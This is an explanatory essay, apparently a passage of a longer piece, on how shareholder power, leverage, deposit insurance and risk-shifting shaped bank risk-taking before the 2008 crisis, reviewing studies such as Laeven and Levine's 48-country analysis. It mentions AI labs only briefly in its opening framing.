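# Shareholder power and bank risk-taking before 2008, and what it implies for AI labs

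## How a bank is funded, who runs it and who pays when it fails

Shareholder power is the ability of a firm's owners to make its managers act in the owners' interest, through votes, board seats, pay or the threat of selling. Several studies found that banks whose owners had more power over management, or whose executives held more of their wealth in the bank's shares, took more risk before the 2008 financial crisis or lost more during it. For banks, these findings cast doubt on the view, which many people hold, that shareholder power guards against careless or self-serving management. They are also relevant to AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, because some people hope that investors will keep the labs from making reckless decisions, although most of the harm from a disaster would fall on others.

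### A simple balance sheet

A bank that owns loans and securities worth 100 might have paid for them with 92 of borrowed money and 8 of its shareholders' money. The 100 are its assets and the 92 its debts. The remaining 8, assets minus debts, is its equity. Part of the 92 comes from depositors, who can usually withdraw their money at any time. The rest comes from other creditors, such as bondholders and the funds that lend to banks for a few days or weeks.

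The bank owes depositors and other creditors a fixed 92, however well it does. Shareholders own the remainder, so every gain or loss reaches them first.

| Value of the assets | Owed to creditors | Shareholders' equity | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | 92 | 12 | 0 |
| 100 | 92 | 8 | 0 |
| 96 | 92 | 4 | 0 |
| 92 | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 92 | 0 | 12 |

A 4% rise in the value of the assets increases the shareholders' stake by half, and a 4% fall cuts it by half. If the assets fall to 92, the stake is worth nothing. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so if the assets fall to 80, they lose their 8 and somebody else bears the other 12.

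The swings are so large because of leverage, the extent to which a firm is funded by debt rather than by its owners' money. *Bank Governance* (Becht, Bolton and Roell, 2026) puts the typical leverage of a bank at about 10 to 1, far above that of most non-financial firms. The largest American banks had even less capital to absorb losses just before the crisis. At the end of 2007, those with more than $250 billion in assets held core capital of only 4.46% of assets, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that insures deposits at US banks. A fall of less than 5% in the value of their assets would have used up that capital.

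Shareholders own the bank and elect a board of directors, which appoints managers to run it, sets their pay and oversees them. A manager whose skills and standing are tied to the bank has more to lose from its failure than an investor with small stakes in fifty companies. *Bank Governance, Regulation, and Risk Taking* (Laeven and Levine, 2008) therefore predicts that managers without a substantial shareholding will want less risk than diversified shareholders do. Depositors and other creditors normally have no vote in how the bank is governed. They also gain nothing if the assets rise to 104, so they have reason to prefer a very safe bank.

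### The safety net

In most industries, lenders who might have to bear the missing 12 would charge a riskier firm more interest or stop lending to it. In banking, two arrangements make lenders less likely to do this.

Deposit insurance is the older of the two. A bank makes long-term loans with money that depositors can withdraw at any time, so it may be unable to pay them if they all take fright and withdraw at once, perhaps only because a similar bank is in trouble. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Deposit Insurance for Banks and Credit Unions* lists such bank runs among the dangers that insurance reassures the public about. Depositors who know that the FDIC will repay them have no need to run, or to ask what the bank does with their money.

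Banks pay for this insurance through premiums, so other banks are the first to bear the cost of covering a failed bank's deposits. Taxpayers are a further backstop, because the FDIC can borrow from the US Treasury, as it did in the early 1990s. For much of the decade before 2007, the law restricted the agency's power to charge most banks any premium. In 2007 it began charging every bank a premium that varied with risk, but the law required it to give many of them credits that offset the bill. Banks that took more risk in those years therefore paid little or nothing extra for their insurance.

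The other arrangement is informal. Creditors expect the state to rescue some banks because they are "too big to fail", meaning that their collapse would badly damage other banks and the economy. A 1991 US law tried to discourage that expectation by generally requiring the FDIC to deal with a failed bank at the lowest cost to the insurance fund, without protecting uninsured creditors. The law allowed an exception where a failure would threaten the whole financial system, and the government first used it in 2008. As Becht and colleagues explain, the expectation of rescue lets large banks borrow more cheaply, which encourages them to grow and take more risk.

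Deposit insurance and the expectation of rescue form the safety net. It keeps panics from spreading, but it also makes the people who supply most of a bank's money less watchful. That makes risk-shifting easier, which means taking risks whose gains go to shareholders and whose losses fall partly on creditors, taxpayers or the public.

### The crisis from mid-2007 to the end of 2008

In the early 2000s, US house prices rose at double-digit rates while lenders relaxed their standards, especially for subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. Financial firms bundled the mortgages into securities, sold many of them around the world and kept others. Once prices stopped rising, borrowers could no longer refinance and defaults climbed. The securities lost value, and creditors lost confidence in the firms that held them. According to the FDIC's official history, *Crisis and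 Response*, the banking industry went from record earnings to severe crisis between mid-2007 and the end of September 2008. Britain nationalised the mortgage bank Northern Rock in February 2008. In March JPMorgan Chase took over the investment bank Bear Stearns, helped by a $29 billion loan from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and in July the mortgage lender IndyMac failed. The worst month was September, when the US government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that support the mortgage market. Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on the 15th, and the insurer AIG obtained $85 billion in emergency credit the next day. On the 25th Washington Mutual, with $307 billion in assets, became the largest failure in the FDIC's history.

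No insured American bank failed in 2005 or 2006. The Congressional Research Service (2014) counted three failures in 2007, 25 in 2008 and 140 in 2009. From the start of 2008 to the end of 2013, 489 banks failed, costing the deposit insurance fund about $73 billion. The FDIC recovered that money from the banking industry through higher premiums and a special levy. The rescues involved larger sums. In October 2008 Congress authorised $700 billion for the Troubled Asset Relief Program, of which about $245 billion went into the capital of financial institutions. The FDIC guaranteed more than $600 billion of their debt, and the Treasury eventually put $189.5 billion into Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These sums were investments and guarantees, so they measure the public money at risk, not the final loss. The damage to the wider economy was far larger. The US lost 8.8 million jobs, and estimates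 by the Government Accountability Office and others put the total cost at $10 trillion to $14 trillion. Even the lower figure is more than a hundred times the insurance fund's loss, although bank failures account for only part of it.

### What officials blamed

In February 2009 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, published an influential early diagnosis of the financial crisis, *The Corporate Governance Lessons from the Financial Crisis* (Kirkpatrick, 2009). It attributed the crisis "to an important extent" to failures of corporate governance, the system by which owners and boards direct and control a company. Boards had not overseen risk, warnings had not been passed up the hierarchy, and pay was too weakly tied to companies' longer-term interests.

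The Swiss bank UBS was his most detailed example. Its board approved a growth plan in 2006 on the understanding that the bank's overall risk would not change much. The board never specifically decided to build up exposure to subprime mortgages, but traders did so by buying mortgage assets, repackaging them and keeping as much as 60% of the resulting securities on the bank's own books. UBS treated the securities it kept as safe and fully hedged, and counted them as zero in its main risk calculation. The board learned the scale of the problem in August 2007. By the end of that year the bank had to recognise losses of $18.7 billion.

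Kirkpatrick did not conclude that shareholders had too little power. But directors are supposed to watch managers on the shareholders' behalf, so others soon went from saying that boards had failed to control managers to saying that owners had. The OECD's *Corporate Governance and the Financial Crisis* (2009), a follow-up four months later, described shareholders as "reactive rather than proactive" and recommended giving them a larger part in choosing directors. In the United States, Senator Charles Schumer wrote on the website Daily Kos that companies had taken too many risks "while their shareholders had too little say". The Shareholder Bill of Rights, which Schumer and Senator Maria Cantwell introduced in May 2009, referred to a "lack of accountability of boards", as quoted by the legal site JD Supra.

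The European Commission was less sure. Its *Corporate governance in financial institutions and remuneration policies* (2010) complained that shareholders had often neglected their role as owners. It also said that some shareholders with investment horizons of three or six months may have encouraged excessive risk, and that aligning directors' interests with theirs had made matters worse. If shareholders were neglectful, getting them more involved should help, but if they wanted the risk, giving them more power would increase it. Becht and colleagues take the second view and think most of the reforms that followed were based on a misdiagnosis.

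If weak shareholders were the problem, as the official view holds, banks whose shareholders had more power should have taken less risk before the crisis and lost less in it. Several teams have tested this prediction, and some of their results contradict it.

### Two measures of risk

To run such a test, a researcher needs a number for how risky a bank is. Two are common.

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a bank's profit must fall to wipe out its equity. Laeven and Levine calculate it from accounting figures:

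z = (return on assets + capital ratio) / standard deviation of return on assets

Return on assets is yearly profit as a percentage of assets, and the capital ratio is equity as a percentage of assets. The standard deviation measures how far return on assets typically differs from its average. If a bank normally earns 1% on its assets and has a capital ratio of 7%, its return has to fall by 8 percentage points, from 1% to −7%, before losses exceed its equity and it becomes insolvent. With a standard deviation of 0.5%, z = (1 + 7) / 0.5 = 16.

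A higher score means a safer bank. The same bank would score 8 if its profits were twice as volatile, and 9 if volatility stayed the same but its capital were only 3.5%. A low score can therefore come from volatile profits or thin equity, and the score alone does not show which. Because a few banks have extremely high scores, Laeven and Levine use the natural logarithm of z, which falls by about 0.69 each time z halves.

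The z-score works better for ranking banks than for measuring how close any one of them is to failure, and a score of 16 should not be read as a probability. If profits followed a bell curve, a fall of 16 standard deviations would practically never happen, but banks are prone to rare and very large losses that the bell curve leaves out. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for a distribution of any shape, limits the chance of such a fall to at most 1/z², or 1 in 256 a year for this bank. Even that limit assumes that past profits give the right average and standard deviation. A bank that bought many mortgage securities in 2005 could report steady profits, and a reassuring z-score, until the defaults began.

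Distance to default uses market prices. It is the gap between the market-implied value of a bank's assets and its debts, measured in standard deviations of asset value. A higher number again means a safer bank. Most loans have no market price, so analysts infer the value and volatility of the assets from the value of the bank's shares, the size of the swings in the share price and the amount of debt. If the assets are worth 100 with an annual standard deviation of 4, a bank with debts of 92 is two standard deviations from default. The measure can change daily and reflects both what investors know and what they get wrong. If investors see no danger in mortgage securities, the banks that hold them will look safe.

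### Why a bad crisis return is not proof of recklessness

Both numbers are calculated from pre-crisis figures, so they describe the risk a bank took. Many studies instead look at how far a bank's shares fell during the crisis, which measures its shareholders' losses. Those losses don't necessarily show how much risk the bank had taken.

*Why Did Some Banks Perform Better During the Credit Crisis?* (Beltratti and Stulz, 2009) followed 98 large banks in 20 countries, whose shares lost 54% on average between July 2007 and December 2008. The worst-performing quarter lost 87% after returning 33% in 2006, while the best-performing quarter lost 17% after returning 8%. Beltratti and Stulz infer that investors had rewarded features that nobody expected to become a weakness, such as a successful business in packaging mortgages, which would mean that the worst-performing banks were unlucky.

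Their figures also fit a less innocent explanation. A bank that knowingly makes a bigger bet on housing will earn more than its rivals in a good year and lose more in a bad one, which is the pattern they found. Share returns cannot separate the two explanations, and there are individual cases that support each. The UBS board did not know what its traders had accumulated. The directors of Northern Rock, according to Kirkpatrick, had read official warnings in early 2007 that funding might dry up, but judged their own model sound and arranged no adequate emergency credit. Countrywide, an American lender with a similar business, did pay for such credit.

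Returns also depend on what happens after a bank gets into trouble. If it sells new shares cheaply to rebuild its equity, it becomes safer, but its existing shareholders usually become poorer. The Italian bank UniCredit did this in January 2012 to meet new capital targets, and Becht and colleagues calculate that its shareholders lost about 28% in five trading days. Beltratti and Stulz found, surprisingly, that banks under more powerful supervisors had worse returns in the crisis. They suspect that those supervisors may have made the banks raise more capital.

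## Why shareholders can gain from risks that lose money overall

A risk can be a bad bet for a bank as a whole and still a good one for its shareholders. Limited liability caps what they lose if it fails, and they keep the whole gain if it pays off. Economists have built an argument on that asymmetry, and it comes down to four premises:

Premise 1: Owners can lose no more than their stake.

Premise 2: Creditors and deposit insurers do not fully charge a bank for the risk it adds.

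Premise 3: Owners therefore want more risk than managers do, because managers' jobs and skills depend on the bank.

Premise 4: Owners with enough power can get the risk they want.

Conclusion: Other things equal, banks whose owners have more power will take more risk.

The first premise is simply limited liability. The other three are claims about how people behave, and each of them fails at some banks.

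### The promise and the switch

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, asked why entrepreneurs don't put up a tiny sum, borrow the rest and own a large company outright. Part of their answer was that nobody would lend $100 million to a firm whose owner had invested $10,000. Such an owner would have a strong incentive to back long shots, because the owner would keep most of any gain, while the lenders would bear most of any loss. They compared this to playing poker with borrowed money while risking only a very small stake of one's own.

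In their main example, an owner can choose between two projects that cost the same and have the same market value, but one has more variable results. The owner promises bondholders the safer project, sells them bonds at a price that reflects the promise, and then switches to the riskier one. The firm is worth the same as before, but its shares are worth more and its bonds less, because the bondholders are exposed to the larger losses and don't share in the larger gains.

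The switch can pay even if the riskier project is worth less than the safer one:

owner's gain = bondholders' loss − fall in the firm's total value

As long as the bondholders lose more than the firm does, the owner comes out ahead.

Galai and Masulis (1976), in *The option pricing model and the risk factor of stock*, used the then-new mathematics of financial options to show how an unexpected change in a firm's assets can affect its shareholders and creditors differently. Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, applied the same mathematics to guarantees of a bank's debts.

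### The deposit guarantee as an option

Let A be the value of a bank's assets when its debts fall due, and D the amount it owes. Assume that a guarantor, such as a deposit insurer, covers all the debts. Then

equity = max(A − D, 0)

guarantor's loss = max(D − A, 0)

where "max" means the larger of the two numbers. Shareholders hold what traders call a call option, a right to buy something at a fixed price with no duty to do so. They can keep the assets by paying D, and they walk away if the assets are worth less than that. The guarantee works like a put option, a right to sell at a fixed price. When the bank fails, the guarantor in effect has to buy the assets for D, however little they are worth.

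Both options become more valuable when the assets become more volatile. Suppose the bank has assets of 100 and debts of 92, and its assets will rise or fall by 5 depending on a coin toss. Then suppose the bank makes a larger bet, so that the assets will rise or fall by 20 instead.

| Bet | Assets afterwards | Equity | Expected equity | Guarantor's loss | Guarantor's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
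| ±5 | 105 or 95 | 13 or 3 | 8 | 0 or 0 | 0 |
| ±20 | 120 or 80 | 28 or 0 | 14 | 0 or 12 | 6 |

The larger bet raises expected equity from 8 to 14 and the guarantor's expected loss from 0 to 6. The expected value of the assets is still 100, so the bet creates no wealth and the shareholders' extra 6 comes entirely from the guarantor.

In a worse version of the bet, the assets rise by 20 or fall by 24. It loses 2 on average, so someone who owned the whole bank and had no debts would turn it down. Expected equity is still 14, because shareholders get nothing whether the assets end up at 80 or 76. The guarantor's expected loss rises to 8.

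Shareholders gain this way only when the possible loss exceeds their equity. With equity of 8, an even bet of up to 8 in either direction leaves their expected equity unchanged. If they had funded 20 of the 100 themselves, the ±20 bet would not raise their expected equity either, which is one reason regulators require banks to hold capital.

Real asset values don't follow a coin toss. The Kansas City Fed's *A method for estimating the price of stablecoin insurance* explains that Merton's method uses the Black-Scholes formula, which prices an option from inputs including the value and volatility of the underlying asset. If the present value of the debts is 92, the formula prices a one-year guarantee for this bank at about 0.1 when the annual volatility of its assets is 5%, 1.1 when it is 10% and 4.3 when it is 20%. An insurer that charged the same premium in all three cases would heavily subsidise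 the riskiest bank. *Bank Capital Adequacy, Deposit Insurance and Security Values, Part I* (1978) shows more generally that increasing the risk of the assets without changing their value makes equity worth more and increases the insurer's potential liability.

### When owners have little left to lose

The incentive is strongest at a bank that is close to failure. Becht and colleagues describe a bank with assets of 30 and debts of 30, so its equity is worth nothing. It can spend 10 on a project that has a 10% chance of returning 80 and otherwise returns nothing. The project returns 8 on average, for an average loss of 2.

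If the bet succeeds, the bank has its remaining 20 plus the payoff of 80, so it repays the creditors' 30 and the owners keep 70. If the bet fails, the creditors get the remaining 20 and lose 10. On average, the owners gain 7 (a 10% chance of 70) and the creditors lose 9 (a 90% chance of losing 10). Managers who act for the owners will make the bet, a strategy known as gambling for resurrection.

Many American thrifts, which took deposits and specialised in mortgages, did something similar in the 1980s. *Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996) describes how a sharp rise in interest rates cut the value of their mortgages and used up much of their capital. Many then used insured deposits to buy junk bonds and commercial property. A large number failed, and taxpayers had to bail out the thrifts' insurance fund.

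Owners can also shift risk without making a new bet, by taking money out of the bank. Suppose the bank facing the ±20 coin toss first pays a dividend of 4. Its shareholders then have 4 in cash and expected equity of 12, for a total of 16, up from 14, while the guarantor's expected loss rises from 6 to 8. If the shareholders instead put in 4, their expected equity rises by only 2, and the guarantor's expected loss falls by 2. Shareholders are therefore reluctant to invest when part of the benefit goes to creditors, a problem economists call debt overhang. Becht and colleagues cite Lehman Brothers, whose chief executive had ample opportunity to raise equity in the year before its bankruptcy but waited until June 2008 and then raised too little.

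Landier, Sraer and Thesmar studied the subprime mortgage lender New Century in detail. When the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in 2004, New Century's $13 billion loan portfolio came under stress. The company responded by moving heavily into interest-only loans, which were more exposed to house prices, and by raising the share of profits it paid out from 5% to 90%. New Century also became a real estate investment trust that year, and US tax law requires such trusts to distribute at least 90% of their taxable income, so the higher payout is weaker evidence than the change in lending. Even so, a lender that sincerely expected house prices to keep rising might have changed its lending in the same way.

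Clearer evidence comes from 2020, when US regulators limited what large banks could pay their shareholders during the pandemic. Fringuellotti and Kroen, whose study Becht and colleagues summarise, found that the banks' shares lost value when the limits came in, while their debt gained value. When regulators relaxed the limits, shares rose and so did the cost of insuring the banks' debt against default. A policy that was simply bad for the banks should have hurt both shareholders and creditors, so the opposite movements suggest that it transferred value between them. These results don't show whether banks with more powerful shareholders would have paid out more.

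Not all troubled banks gamble. Peydró and others found that fragile Italian banks reduced their risk in crises. Becht and colleagues reply that the study may have measured overall risk rather than risk-shifting, since a bank can lower its measured risk while moving into assets with better payoffs for its shareholders. They may be right, but this explanation makes the theory harder to refute. It also means standard risk measures, such as the z-score, could miss some risk-shifting.

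### Whether creditors charge for the risk

Jensen and Meckling pointed out that the switch can fail if bondholders expect it, because they will pay only what the bonds are worth under the riskier project. The bondholders then lose nothing, and the owner bears any fall in the firm's value.

The same holds for the guarantor in the coin toss. If it charged the shareholders 6 for the ±20 bet, they would have 8 left, as before. Charging them 8 for the version that loses money on average would leave them with 6, so they would refuse the bet. The argument that shareholders will take bad bets therefore depends mainly on the assumption that creditors and insurers undercharge.

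Creditors can also write restrictions into their contracts, and bond agreements often limit dividends or further borrowing. But Jensen and Meckling argue that complete protection would take rules so detailed that the bondholders would almost have to run the firm. Banks are especially hard to restrict this way. Becht and colleagues note that a manufacturer usually has to build something before it can take much more risk, whereas a bank can add risk quickly through trading or lending, often in assets that outsiders struggle to value.

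Insured depositors have no reason to limit a bank's risk-taking, so the insurer has to do it. In the years when the law kept the FDIC from charging most banks, more than 95% of insured institutions paid no premiums, and they could take more risk without being charged as long as they kept their good supervisory rating. The San Francisco Fed has pointed out that an insurer can also protect itself by closing a failing bank before its net worth is gone. To do that, the insurer has to know what the bank's assets are really worth and act while the bank's accounts may still look healthy.

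Uninsured creditors are a more serious objection to the premise, because they can charge more or leave, and short-term lenders usually do leave as a firm approaches insolvency. *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking* (Furlong and Kwan, 2005) cites several studies in which riskier banks paid higher interest on uninsured debt, and some in which those rates became more sensitive to risk in the 1990s. But uninsured creditors are sometimes rescued without having paid for the protection. In 2023, after several banks failed, the authorities extended deposit insurance to uninsured depositors (San Francisco Fed, *Bank Franchise as a Stabilizing Force*). The link between guarantees and risk is also disputed. *Deposit insurance isn't the moral hazard you think it is* (Axios, 2023) reported that the sociologists Kim Pernell and Jiwook Jung found less dangerous behaviour where the government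 backstop was bigger.

Creditors probably charge for part of the risk, mostly the part they can see. Before mid-2007, few of them saw much danger in mortgage securities.

Even if creditors charged a bank fully for the risk they bear, shareholders could still gain from risks that lose money overall. A bank's failure also hurts other banks, borrowers and workers who have no contract with it and so cannot charge it for that risk. Becht and colleagues treat this as a separate conflict, between the bank and society. Shareholders and creditors may agree on a strategy that profits both, even if its expected cost to everyone else is larger than their combined gain.

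### A valuable bank has more to lose

Shareholders don't always want the larger bet, because a bank that fails loses its future profits as well as its capital. Economists call the present value of those profits the bank's franchise value or charter value. It can come from efficient management, limits on competition, or knowledge about borrowers that the bank has built up over years and a rival could not easily take over.

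Suppose the bank in the coin toss has a franchise worth F, which it loses if it fails. Shareholders who choose the ±5 bet have 8 + F on average. Those who choose ±20 have 14 + F/2 on average, because they keep the franchise only half the time. The larger bet is better for them only if F is less than 12.

Keeley (1990) used this idea in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* to explain why US deposit insurance ran into major problems only in the early 1980s. The insurance had encouraged excessive risk from the start, because premiums did not vary with risk, yet it had worked well for most of fifty years. Keeley argued that growing competition had reduced charter values, which led banks to hold riskier assets and less capital. The 1988 working-paper version tested this using data from 1970 to 1986 on 85 large bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks.

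Demsetz and colleagues extended the analysis to 1986–94, using more than 100 holding companies. They estimated franchise value by comparing each company's market value with the book value of its assets. Companies with more franchise value had less volatile share prices, held more capital and spread their loans more widely, but they were about as inclined as others to make risky loans.

This restraint may have been weakening in the years before the crisis. Furlong and Kwan studied 1986 to 2003 and found that charter value clearly restrained risk in the early years, when charter values were low on average. The effect then weakened, even though charter values had risen substantially. They thought charter value mattered less because banks were better capitalised and investors more alert. Their draft dates from April 2005, and events over the next three years cast doubt on that explanation.

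*Bank Profitability, Leverage Constraints, and Risk-Taking* (Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu, 2019) presents a model in which a profitable bank can borrow more easily and so take risks on a larger scale. High profits give shareholders more to lose, but they also let the bank borrow more to gamble with, and either effect can be stronger. A bank's profits in 2006 are therefore a poor guide to how cautious its owners wanted it to be.

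### Owners who want caution and managers who gamble

The argument applies to diversified owners, for whom the bank is one investment among many. A family with its whole fortune in one bank has good reason to be careful, perhaps as much as the bank's managers do. Capital rules don't necessarily make a diversified owner more careful. Laeven and Levine point out that these rules can force a bank to raise more equity without making its most influential owner invest any more money.

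Jensen and Meckling thought that managers who would struggle to find equivalent work might avoid risking bankruptcy even when shareholders would gain from the risk. In Gorton and Rosen's 1995 model, by contrast, bad managers gamble when a bank's prospects are declining, to hide the fact from shareholders. If such gambling is the usual problem, giving shareholders more power should make a bank safer.

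Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1997), in *Agency Problems and Risk Taking at Banks*, tested how ownership and franchise value together affect risk. They followed 367 US bank holding companies from 1991 to 1995 and measured risk by the volatility of their shares. Ownership was related to risk only at banks with low franchise value, where owners and managers should disagree most. At those banks, risk was higher when managers and other insiders held more shares, and when shareholders with stakes of at least 5% held more in total.

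This evidence is limited because the relationship between insider shareholdings and risk came entirely from banks whose insiders held no shares, about 4% of the sample. These banks took less risk than similar banks whose insiders held some. Most of them gave insiders a stake within a year, and their risk then increased. Among banks where insiders held shares, those with low franchise value took about 50% more risk than those with high franchise value, which suggests that managers were already doing what shareholders wanted.

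If that is right, owners' power matters only where managers would otherwise refuse the risk. A study could therefore find that banks with strong and weak owners take similar risks, even if risk-shifting is widespread. The years 1991 to 1995 were also fairly calm, and Demsetz and colleagues acknowledge that unresolved conflicts between owners and managers may have caused some banks' low franchise value, rather than resulted from it.

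Whether owners can get their way depends partly on the size of their stakes. A shareholder with 0.01% of a bank who spends their own time and money on changing its strategy receives only 0.01% of the benefit. Larger owners have more votes and more reason to use them, a point Laeven and Levine take from the economists Shleifer and Vishny. Small owners can still have influence if the law protects them well, if managers fear a takeover, or if managers' pay depends on the share price.

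### Three readings of a link between power and losses

Suppose a study finds that banks with more powerful shareholders lost more in 2008. One explanation is risk-shifting, meaning that the shareholders got their banks to make bets whose losses would fall partly on other people. On this reading, the bets were in the shareholders' interest when the banks made them, even though they later lost money.

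Another explanation is short-term pressure, which pushes managers to raise current earnings or the current share price at the expense of later results. On this account, the pressure also hurts the bank's long-term shareholders. The de Larosière report, which advised the European Union in 2009, took this view, and reformers responded by making executives wait years for part of their pay. Becht and colleagues object that the length of the wait doesn't matter. An executive whose shares arrive in five years still gains from volatility if creditors or taxpayers absorb the worst losses.

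The last reading is that managers and the market both thought mortgage securities were much safer than they were. On this reading, powerful shareholders pushed harder for what looked like a sound business, while weaker ones let managers pass it up. Nobody intended to leave losses to the taxpayer, although the taxpayer may have ended up with them.

| Reading | What shareholders expected | Where the link should be strongest | Prices when the bank adds risk |
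|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-shifting | A gain partly at others' expense | Banks with thin equity, low franchise value and a generous safety net | Shares rise; debt without a guarantee falls |
| Short-term pressure | A quick gain, with a later cost to those who stay | Banks whose investors or managers can sell soon | Shares rise, then fall back as the later costs emerge |
| Shared misjudgment | Good profits with little danger | Banks with the best access to the assets that investors misjudged | Shares rise; debt holds its value until the bad news |

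Measures of risk taken before the crisis help distinguish risk-shifting from misjudgment or bad luck. If banks with powerful owners already had lower z-scores or more volatile shares in 2006, someone could have known they were riskier, which makes an innocent mistake less plausible. If they looked like other banks in 2006 and differed only in their later losses, misjudgment or bad luck would explain the result just as well as risk-shifting.

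Executives who kept their own shares until the crash could still have been risk-shifting. They probably did not foresee the crash, since they would have sold if they had. But in the ±20 coin toss, a manager who holds shares can know the odds exactly, take the bet because it raises the shares' expected value, and lose everything half the time.

The most direct test for risk-shifting is to compare similar banks whose owners bear different shares of the losses. Risk-shifting should shrink as the owners' share grows, but there is no obvious reason why a desire for quick profits would depend on who pays for a failure. Misjudgment is harder to separate from risk-shifting, because people who will bear a loss have more reason to look for it. A guarantee can prolong an honest mistake, because creditors who expect a rescue have little reason to ask whether mortgage securities are safe.

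## Banks with one large owner

If powerful owners push banks towards risk, the effect should be clearest at a bank with one large shareholder. In an early test, *Ownership Structure, Deregulation, and Bank Risk Taking*, Saunders, Strock and Travlos (1990) compared US banks controlled by their shareholders with banks controlled by managers who held few shares. They expected the shareholder-controlled banks to take more risk, and the difference to grow when the government loosened its rules. From 1979 to 1982, a period of relative deregulation, the shareholder-controlled banks did take significantly more risk.

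For decades, US rules had capped the interest that banks could pay on deposits, which limited competition for savers' money. Beebe, an economist at the San Francisco Fed, described how a new kind of savings certificate in 1978 and Acts of Congress in 1980 and 1982 removed almost all of those caps. The 1980 Act also raised the limit on deposit insurance from $40,000 to $100,000. These changes reduced franchise value and extended deposit insurance, which should have widened the gap between diversified shareholders' appetite for risk and managers'. The result therefore fits the theory, but interest rates also rose steeply in those years, so deregulation was not the only change.

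Saunders and colleagues measured risk by the volatility of a bank's shares. As Demsetz and colleagues summarise the result, banks whose managers and other insiders held more shares had more firm-specific risk, meaning share-price swings that the wider market does not explain. This is evidence about managers who share owners' interests because they hold shares themselves, and weaker evidence about outside shareholders who overrule managers. The result also has a rival explanation, which is entrenchment. Gorton and Rosen used it to explain their finding that risk at large US bank holding companies first rose with insiders' shareholdings and then fell. Managers with a moderate stake may have enough votes to protect their jobs, but not enough shares to suffer much from their own bad decisions.

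Cebenoyan, Cooperman and Register, in *Deregulation, Reregulation, Equity Ownership, and S&L Risk-Taking*, studied savings and loans, a type of thrift. They argued that managers with large shareholdings weigh the subsidy from deposit insurance against the penalties regulators impose for risk. Their results supported this, since the link between shareholdings and risk depended on the regulatory regime.

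### Laeven and Levine's 48 countries

Laeven and Levine looked for large owners directly by recording who owned the ten largest listed banks in each of 48 countries in 2001, or fewer where a country did not have ten. They then calculated each bank's z-score from its accounts for 1996 to 2001. The *Journal of Financial Economics* published the study in 2009, but the estimates below come from the more detailed working paper of June 2008.

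A bank's owner often holds its shares through another company. Suppose a family owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 40% of a bank. The family controls 40% of the bank's votes but is entitled to only 24% of its profits (60% of 40%). Laeven and Levine followed such chains to the ultimate owner. They counted an owner as large if it had more than 10% of the votes, and measured its share of the profits. For banks without a large owner, which are called widely held, they set this share to zero.

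They used the share of profits because it determines how much an owner gains from extra risk. In the example, the gap between 40% and 24% also gives the family a reason to run the bank for its own benefit at the other shareholders' expense. But that gap was not significantly linked to risk in their data.

The largest owner was entitled to 27% of the profits on average, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. In the basic comparison, a share 28 points higher goes with a log z-score 0.42 lower than the average of 2.8, or a z-score of about 11 instead of about 16. A bank that normally earns 1% on its assets and has a capital ratio of 7% would have the same drop in z-score if its profits became 45% more volatile or its capital ratio fell to 4.5%.

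Much of this difference comes from comparing banks in different countries. None of the seven Canadian banks in the sample had a large owner, and their typical z-score was about 45. At the seven Indonesian banks, the largest owner had 75% of the profits on average, and the typical z-score was about 2. But the period includes the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, which would have hurt Indonesian banks whoever owned them.

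Laeven and Levine dealt with this by adding country fixed effects, which essentially compare each bank only with others in the same country. The estimate fell by at least half.

| Comparison | Change in log z-score if the owner's share goes from 0 to 100% | Z-score after a 28-point rise, starting from 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | −1.47 | 11 |
| Adjusted for national income per person | −1.25 | 12 |
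| Adjusted for many bank and country traits | −0.95 | 13 |
| Within countries only | −0.62 | 14 |
| Z-score measured in 2002–04 | −0.66 | 14 |
| Instrumental variable | −3.12 | 7 |

The within-country figure deserves the most weight, but it is also one of the least certain. Laeven and Levine call it significant at the 6% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a link this strong about 6% of the time. The standard error in their table is 0.39, which puts that probability at 11% or 12% on the usual two-sided test. The effect is still in the direction the theory predicts, but a fall from 16 to 14 is much smaller than the basic estimate implies.

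Other measures of risk gave similar results to the z-score. The annual volatility of a bank's stock averaged 47%, and was about 7 percentage points higher when an owner's share was 28 points higher. Earnings were also more volatile, though the evidence for this was slightly weaker. The results held when Laeven and Levine raised the threshold for a large owner to 20% of the votes, and when they left out widely held banks.

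They also tested whether a family with its whole fortune in one bank would be more cautious, and found no evidence of it. Risk did not level off or fall at the largest stakes, and accounting for founders or their descendants on the board did not change the results. Managers' own shareholdings had no significant link to risk after controlling for the largest owner's share. This is in tension with Saunders and colleagues' result, but in half of the countries no bank had managers with more than 1% of the shares, so there was little to measure.

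### Did the owner or the risk come first?

Large shareholders might own risky banks without having made them risky. Small shareholders find it hard to monitor a complicated, volatile bank, so such a bank may need a large owner. Also, if a government rescued a failing bank in 1998 and took most of its shares, the bank would appear in the 2001 data with a large owner and a very low z-score.

The state was the largest owner at almost a fifth of the banks, but Laeven and Levine's result held when they allowed for state ownership or recent government intervention in a bank. They also checked 200 of the banks again in 2005 and found that ownership had barely changed except after events such as mergers, so owners don't seem to come and go with a bank's risk. Measuring risk in 2002–04, after they had recorded ownership, also makes it less likely that risk shaped ownership, but it leaves out banks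 that had failed or merged in the meantime. According to Demsetz and colleagues, Houston and James found that among US banks in the 1980s, a bank's risk did not affect how many shares its insiders held.

The most ambitious check used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects ownership but affects risk only through ownership. If banks with more of it are also riskier, ownership must be the reason. For each bank, Laeven and Levine used the average share of profits held by the largest owners of the other banks in its country, because one bank's troubles are unlikely to change who owns its competitors. The estimated effect of ownership on risk more than doubled, and they concluded that the simpler comparison understates the true effect.

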